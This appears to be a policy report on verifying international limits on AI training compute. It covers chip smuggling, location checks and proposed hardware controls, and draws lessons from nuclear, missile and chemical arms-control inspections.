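AI chips are indisputably being diverted to unauthorised countries, but the exact volume is unknown, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. US authorities have hidden trackers in some server shipments to learn how many get past export controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters.

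The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s in one place, 140,000 could finish the example run in three weeks, and 10,000 could finish it in about nine and a half months. But the smuggled chips include different models and belong to many owners, so a single secret run of that size would be much harder to arrange. The estimate also leaves out chips smuggled in other years.

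Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly used front companies to get far more chips from TSMC itself, over 2 million according to CSIS. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor combines two of these chips, so the purchase could have supplied up to a million processors. TSMC knew how many chips it had made, but apparently not who was buying them. A register would therefore need to record the real owner behind each purchase as well as a serial number.

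### What a reply time can prove

Location verification checks whether a chip is at its registered location. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an owner could fake them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key that identifies the chip, and the landmark times the reply.

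No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after a message was sent to it, the signal travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is within 150 km of the sender. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

| Time until the reply arrives | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance through fibre |
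|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliseconds | 45 km | 30 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

A cautious verifier would use the first distance, in case the signal went partly by radio. For example, Guangzhou in southern China is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. A chip there couldn't answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in less than 17 milliseconds, so a reply after 5 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in Guangzhou. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

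An owner can delay a chip's reply to the test but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip may seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or from a congested network. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to tell one country from another, but not to tell a declared data centre from an undeclared one across town, which inspectors for a pacing agreement have to do.

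Relying on a prompt reply also assumes that the secret key has stayed inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because someone who extracted the key could answer from another place. Even a genuine reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without that information, and that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale.

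A chip that doesn't respond at all may be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre. If one chip in 200 stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, a register of 10 million would produce 50,000 cases to explain. CSET therefore recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections. How quickly inspectors follow up determines how long detection takes. If they waited a week, a party that had disconnected 100,000 chips would already have completed about a quarter of the example run.

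Timing a chip's replies needn't cost much. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes doing it purely in software. IAPS estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that the method has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. Tech Policy Press is right that location alone proves little, but the objection about scale applies more to tracking every chip continuously than to timing an occasional reply.

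### What the United States requires so far

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether someone has diverted an exported AI chip. Timed replies are one option, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company statements as the others.

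The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its later decision to require tracking software from some customers makes his account more believable.

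The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" audits mentioned in the bill needn't be random or at short notice, so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived.

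The bill is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed. Of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, the leaders hadn't released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

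Nvidia acted first, saying on 30 November that newer companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It hasn't said when the requirement will begin. The software estimates the chips' location from server data and signal delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), while OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

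Tracking exported chips doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round limits on physical shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

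"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take over ten years on that many chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting the work between them.

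Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned customers.

The rule is useful for a pacing agreement because it makes data centres find out which company is really behind each large customer. But it doesn't require a record of what those customers compute, and it doesn't limit American companies. The Chip Security Act has a similar gap because it covers only chips sent abroad, while most of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States. A Chinese official therefore couldn't use either measure to learn anything about the largest American training runs.

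### Limits built into the hardware

Location checks only report where a chip is. Other proposed mechanisms would record what it does or stop it from doing certain things.

An expiring usage licence works like a prepaid electricity meter. The licensing authority signs a code that gives one chip an allowance of hours or operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new code, which can be done without an internet connection. The allowance has to be small because the example run takes only 29 days, during which each of its 100,000 chips performs 10^21 operations. With 30-day licences, a party could renew honestly one last time and then finish the whole run. Weekly licences would stop the run about a quarter of the way through.

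Limits on linking chips can slow large training runs while still allowing inference, because training requires sending far more data between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Users' questions and the model's answers are only text, so they fit through a slow link. A group producing 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model together, groups must exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes, which would take nine days at one megabyte a second.

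One isolated group of 128 H100s would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. Better algorithms weaken this limit, just as they weaken a ceiling on operations. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, then after two years the group could train an equally capable model in less than two years. Researchers are also finding ways to train while exchanging less data less often, so the permitted link speed would have to fall over time. Slow links also wouldn't prevent a company from collecting a model's answers and using them as training data elsewhere.

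A signed usage record gives auditors evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's log, though it doesn't prevent any use of the chip. The chip records how long it was busy and perhaps which code it ran, then signs the entry with its key. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that features inside the chip could eventually give the smallest margin of error. This would greatly help compute accounting, because a few per cent of unexplained chip time in a large fleet can hide a frontier run.

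The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It attaches a secure processor to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. It is flexible because the parties could load new rules without replacing any hardware, for instance to lower a ceiling on training operations each year.

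| Mechanism | What it enforces | How tampering would show | How it could reach most chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | A chip stops or slows without a new allowance | The site draws power while its chips have no valid licences | In new chips, after the design work and one or two years of sales |
| Limit on links | Groups of chips can't efficiently train together | New cables, broken seals or traffic above the limit | On existing chips, as fast as crews can refit the sites |
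| Signed usage record | Nothing directly | A break in the chain, or totals that don't fit the power used | Sooner in software; a secure version may need new chips |
| FlexHEG | Whatever rules the parties load | A damaged enclosure or a destroyed chip | By retrofit once engineers have tested it, or in new chips |

The times for new chips assume that the world's stock doubles every year, so a feature built into every new chip would be in half of all chips after one year and three quarters after two. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it. Two years later, pilots of related devices, such as Amodo's network taps, still cover a rack rather than a data centre.

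Retrofitting would be a large job even if the device were ready. Ten million chips, at eight per server, fill 1.25 million servers. If each crew could refit 20 servers a day for 250 days a year, 250 crews could finish in a year. That is far fewer people than it takes to build the data centres, but the crews would need access to every site.

### Back doors, surveillance and old chips

A feature that can report on a chip or stop it looks much like a back door, a hidden way into a device. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American AI experts, which isn't strong evidence. But the US government was hiding trackers in server shipments at the time, so the suspicion wasn't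 unreasonable.

Nvidia has said there should be no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it requires none of these. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is a good answer for location checks, but it also means the act couldn't be the legal basis for expiring licences or limits on links, which work by hindering the chip.

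Tracking could also help a government watch its own citizens and companies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a timed reply reveals neither a chip's exact location nor the data it is processing. Usage records and FlexHEG devices could reveal much more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes monitoring only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and keeping models and data confidential during the checks. This would protect ordinary computer users, but a large AI company would still have to trust whoever received the records.

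Chips installed before the new features arrive may be the hardest problem to solve. If 10 million older chips remain in use, a hidden run needs only 1% of them, even if they are a small fraction of the world's stock. Better algorithms also make older chips more useful every year. Software checks and external devices can cover some of them, and a register can at least record where the rest are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the parties may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

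American mechanisms also can't cover the chips China makes for itself. If China switched to domestic chips to escape Nvidia's tracking, a larger share of its compute would fall outside the American system. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. That helps if those countries agree to inspections, but it doesn't show what China's own factories produce. An agreement would need inspectors or production records at those factories as well as at TSMC.

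### Whether rivals could trust the same tool

Under export controls, the American government checks on foreign buyers and has the chips' American maker on its side, but under a pacing agreement China would also be checking on American companies. China would need to trust that Nvidia hadn't kept copies of the secret keys for chips in Texas, since someone with a copy could answer a location check in place of a chip that had been moved. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

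CSET wants a third party certified by BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, to run the location system, to avoid conflicts of interest. Beijing would be unlikely to accept such an operator. The timing method favours neither side, so each government could run its own landmark servers and compare results. They would still need a way to trust the keys. Witnesses could be present at the factories when chips receive their keys, but a manufacturer could have sabotaged the chip in a way that witnesses can't see.

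A device outside the chip seems a better basis for an agreement between rivals than a feature built into it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of built-in features, while both sides could examine external devices before attaching them to existing chips. Those devices could also start by taking measurements and leave enforcement to governments.

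Enforcement by hardware requires deciding who holds the keys to the licences. If every licence needs signatures from both governments, either can shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each government can license its own chips, so the limit binds neither. Requiring two signatures out of three, with an international body holding the third key, avoids both problems but gives that body great power in a dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises caution with any verification tool that can also enforce, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

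Rival US companies could use the tracking tools much more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic are under the same government, which could extend a chip register to domestic data centres and have auditors compare it with each company's compute reports. This would require a new law covering chips in the US, since the current measures are meant to control exports.

China would also need a reason to accept monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that governments could replace some blanket export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. American companies would gain sales, and China would get better chips in exchange for letting others see how it used them. The AI Overwatch Act would make that trade harder to offer for the chips China wants most, at least for the first 18 months.

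## How limits on nuclear material and missiles were verified

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, lets states without nuclear weapons run reactors and enrichment plants. In return, they promise never to build a bomb and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check where their uranium and plutonium go. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own missiles, and from 1988 they stationed inspectors at each other's factories. Baker (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Several failed, though seldom because inspectors measured something wrongly.

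### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

Nuclear material accountancy starts with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear sites and the material at each one, and the operators record everything that arrives or leaves. At intervals they also measure what is actually there. The difference between the records and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock.

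Inspectors check these figures by counting and weighing containers, using radiation detectors, and sending samples to a laboratory. They measure a random selection more precisely, in case someone has taken a little from many containers. Starting during construction, they also compare the buildings with the floor plans to look for hidden ways out.

Measuring all the material at every visit would be slow, and dangerous in radioactive areas. Inspectors therefore put tamper-evident seals on stored containers and leave cameras running. If neither the seals nor the footage shows that anyone has touched the material, inspectors continue to rely on the last measurement.

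The accounts must be precise enough to reveal the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, assuming it had everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
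| Uranium metal enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The faster a state could use a material, the more often inspectors come. Baker gives the usual interval as one, three or twelve months.

Reactor fuel comes in separate assemblies that can be counted, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from used fuel, passes through tanks and pipes, and measurements of it differ slightly even when none is stolen. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the amount processed. For a plant that handles 800 kg in a year, that is 8 kg, so its accounts would come out at least 8 kg short about 16% of the time even without theft. To catch an 8 kg theft 95% of the time, with false alarms only 5% of the time, inspectors would need a standard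 error of 2.4 kg. The plant would therefore have to close its accounts after every 240 kg or so. A thief could still take 2 kg at a time, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

Compute accounting involves both kinds of quantity. Chips are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so their count should balance exactly. Chip-hours are more like plutonium in a pipe, because idle time and faults leave a gap in the records even when nobody cheats. Under a ceiling of 10^26 operations, the significant quantity would be the example run's 69 million chip-hours. For a fleet of 1.7 million H100s, auditors who wanted the same 95% and 5% would need a standard error of about 21 million chip-hours, or 1.7% of a month's total. That is looser than the IAEA expects of a plutonium plant, but probably stricter than the 6% margin that Dean and Larsen think compute auditors could achieve.

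Accountancy has a good record where inspectors have applied it. According to Baker, no state has tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons. But states that wanted a bomb could more easily build an undeclared site.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

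Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The areas they checked took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare everything and accept inspections at suspected sites. The first team soon located most of the declared fuel, some of it in pits on farmland where Iraqis had buried it during the bombing, so the accounts had been broadly right about the material they covered. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. The site was an enrichment plant that used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes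 with large magnets. The United States had given up this method decades earlier because it was inefficient.

The second team traced some of the magnets to a military camp. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team traced it to another camp and arrived without warning. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

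On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, about forty times the 10 tonnes that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Iraq had never reported the uranium, so the accounts couldn't show it as missing. According to an IAEA statement published by the Acronym Institute, the agency had reconstructed and dismantled the whole programme by December 1998. That required seven years and the powers that came with Iraq's military defeat.

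Baker lists several explanations for the gap in the original rules. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites. They also thought that most states couldn't master the whole process alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors with wide access.

In 1993 the IAEA began work to strengthen its safeguards, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, and would now also check whether it was complete. States that adopt the protocol must report related activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, even if no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country. Wiping a surface with a cloth can pick up particles of undeclared uranium, which inspectors found at three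 sites in Iran.

The protocol is only a partial fix, since each state has to adopt it separately and many haven't. The IAEA also still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under the protocol, which could mean that the protocol deters cheating or that states likely to cheat don't adopt it.

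A register of AI chips could fail as Iraq's accounts did, with every declared chip accounted for while a hidden data centre trained a model. An agreement would therefore need to include a right to visit undeclared sites from the start. Electricity use would again be a useful clue, since 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. The calutrons are also a reason not to ignore old chips just because they are inefficient, since a determined state may use them anyway.

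### The Iran agreement and breakout time

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other countries, including the United States and China, is the closest nuclear precedent for pacing because it slowed an activity without banning it. Iran would limit uranium enrichment over 15 years and admit inspectors, and the other countries would lift economic sanctions, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

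Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It could enrich to no more than 3.67% and could keep no more than 300 kg of the product. These limits were meant to lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned them:

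breakout time = (work needed for one bomb − work already done on the stockpile) / work the centrifuges do in a year.

The cap on centrifuges kept the last term small, and the other two caps limited Iran's head start. The US government estimated breakout time at two to three months before the agreement and about a year under it. If inspectors had noticed within a few weeks that Iran was rushing toward a bomb, other governments would have had most of a year to respond.

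The IAEA monitored Iran's uranium mines and mills, its centrifuge workshops and the stores that held its surplus centrifuges. Iran also needed approval through the UN Security Council for many nuclear-related imports, which made a secret supply chain harder to build. This monitoring, including work under the Additional Protocol, cost the IAEA €10.4 million a year (IAEA, 2025).

The agreement took full effect on 16 January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had completed the first steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran implemented various restrictions and gave the IAEA additional information. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA's reports still showed Iran keeping to the limits on enrichment and stockpile. Iran began openly exceeding those limits the next year. On 23 February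 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments altogether, including the protocol, according to the IAEA (2025).

Iran then built up a stockpile that the agreement would have prohibited. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

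In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judges that the strikes badly set back both verification and the nuclear programme. Iran has since let inspectors into most of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. It declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025 but still hadn't opened it to inspectors in November 2026 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. In a letter to the agency, quoted in Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Iran says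 it can't discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks.

The checks worked while both sides wanted the agreement, but they couldn't stop either side from leaving. A pacing agreement would have the same weakness, and the first party to leave would still have its chips and researchers.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Anthropic's loose model for a joint slowdown, went further than a slowdown by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They finished in May 1991. According to FAS, 129 American inspection teams took part in the eliminations during the treaty's first three years.

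Even after destroying the declared missiles, either country could have made more. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Each country therefore stationed up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter day and night for up to 13 years, but could not go inside.

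At Votkinsk, the inspectors weighed and measured any railway wagon big enough to carry a banned missile. They could scan the missile inside its canister to distinguish a banned SS-20, whose second stage was 2.87 metres long, from a permitted SS-25, whose second stage was 3.07 metres long. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year and eight were banned ones in disguise, opening eight canisters at random would have had a 59% chance of exposing at least one, even without the scans.

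Inspectors could monitor a chip factory in much the same way, counting the chips that leave without learning how they are made. Chips would be harder to track at the gate than missiles, because a person can carry one by hand, while a missile needs a railway wagon. The count also wouldn't show how the chips were used, and the same chip can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors didn't have this problem with the SS-20, because the missile itself was illegal wherever it went.

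Some of the banned missiles were in allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspectors needed those countries' consent. Inspectors under a US–China agreement would likewise need consent from any other country where American or Chinese companies rent data centres.

The inspectors' right to stay at the gates ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, mostly by satellite and other remote means, had been adequate, though the timing of the accusation leaves some doubt. Detecting the missile didn't bring Russia back into compliance. Russia then promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles. According to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium*, the promise gave nobody a right to inspect, and Russia later dropped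 it.

### What carries over to AI compute

Baker's comparison gives reason for cautious optimism about rules for training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. Companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Companies also worry about trade secrets, yet inspectors have worked close to centrifuges and warheads. Under the New START treaty of 2010, soft covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

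This optimism depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later. Nuclear inspection also started small and expanded. The IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But the expansion took decades, including about 25 years between the first comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

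Later work has advanced the first preparation more than the second. Baker assumed that checking features would be built into chips, whereas engineers such as Cankaya and the team at Amodo now favour external devices. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour before it occurs. This is a serious problem for an agreement about what models may do, but it matters less for a limit on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure their power use.

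The involvement of private companies is probably not a fundamental obstacle to verification. IAEA inspectors already check privately owned nuclear plants, and governments require the operators to keep accounts of their nuclear material. When other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear-weapon states offered their own commercial plants for inspection. The US government could similarly offer American data centres, but it would have to impose inspections on companies that compete with one another as well as with China.

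A bigger difference is how quickly a party could break the agreement. Iran would have had to reinstall centrifuges or spend months enriching with the ones it had, but a company can move chips from serving customers to training by changing the software. To give the example run a breakout time of one year, an agreement would have to limit each party to about 7,900 H100s usable for training, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's estimated fleet. The other chips would need to be in sealed storage, or connected by links too slow for training, so that reassigning them took time and left evidence.

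The amount of compute that inspectors have to detect would also fall as algorithms improve. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year, even if, as some critics think, a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the IAEA's significant quantities. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, the significant quantity for compute falls from 69 million chip-hours to under 12 million. The monthly accounts for a fleet of 1.7 million H100s would then need a standard error of about 0.3%, and the one-year breakout limit would drop to 1,300 chips.

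A secret training run discovered late would also be harder to remedy than a secret nuclear programme. Inspectors in Iraq removed the highly enriched uranium and destroyed the magnets, but nobody could confirm that every copy of a trained model had been destroyed. Training also leaves no physical trace comparable to uranium particles, so inspectors might find little in a secret data centre that had been emptied.

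The treaties offer the least help with enforcement. The IAEA can report a state just because it can't confirm compliance, so a state that cheats can't avoid a report by refusing inspectors entry. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, and other governments decide how to respond. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto sanctions. The United States and China both have vetoes, so neither could expect the Council to punish the other for a forbidden training run.

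## How limits on chemical plants, biological laboratories and warships were verified

Weapons-grade uranium has few ordinary uses, so finding an undeclared stock of it is strong evidence of cheating. Chemical plants, vaccine laboratories and shipyards, like data centres, are harder to police because most of their work is legal and their equipment can also be used for forbidden work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial factories. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 relied on governments to report their own ships.

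### What chemical companies declare

The chemical convention bans any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the convention's lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which plants must report their work and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sorts the listed chemicals by how much peaceful use they have. The inspection figures below come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

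| Category | Peaceful use | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in some inks | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Large-scale industry | Organic chemicals on no schedule | 130 |

Small users of Schedule 2 chemicals are exempt from declaring them under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's CWC National Authority, gives the yearly thresholds as 1 kg, 100 kg or one tonne, depending on the chemical.

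Inspectors may visit roughly 5,000 declared sites worldwide, about 4,000 of them in the last category. Plants in that category receive 130 visits a year, so a government that hid a weapons line in one would run only about a 3% risk of a routine visit in any year. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but it warned in March that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

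Inspectors have verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Members have also destroyed or converted all 97 declared chemical weapons factories.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its lists in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. They did so after a nerve agent from the Soviet-designed Novichok family poisoned people in Salisbury, England. An agreement that listed forbidden training methods would need its first revision much sooner.

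### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies had as many trade secrets as AI companies do, yet their associations campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the main American association represented 193 companies with over 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, and had supported the convention for more than a decade. About 2,000 American companies would have to comply in some way. ICCA, the industry's world council, calls its support "full and unconditional".

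Governments tested the inspection rules in working chemical plants before signing a treaty. For example, the negotiating record of the Conference on Disarmament (1992) lists a report from Australia on a trial inspection of a commercial chemical site. Such trials let companies learn what inspectors would see while the text could still be changed.

Companies also had a commercial motive. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, so a company whose government stayed out would lose customers. A pacing agreement could offer a similar reward by letting members buy advanced chips more freely than outsiders. AI companies could also copy the trial inspections now. The closest example so far is Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have assessed the speed of the company's research but haven't audited its chips.

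### Managed access and the unused challenge inspection

The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands a visit to any place, declared or not, in another member's territory. The other member can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable for challenge inspections. The host country learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must begin recording vehicles that leave the site. It must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival and let it in within 108 hours of arrival. Inspectors can later examine departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.

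The host of a challenge inspection could therefore have five days between receiving notice and inspectors entering. That may be acceptable for chemical weapons, since production equipment is bulky and chemicals leave traces. But an operator could erase a data centre's working memory in minutes, and even a large model fits on a pocket-sized drive. A challenge inspection of a data centre would need evidence saved beforehand, such as snapshots on the chips, or a duty to preserve everything once notice is given.

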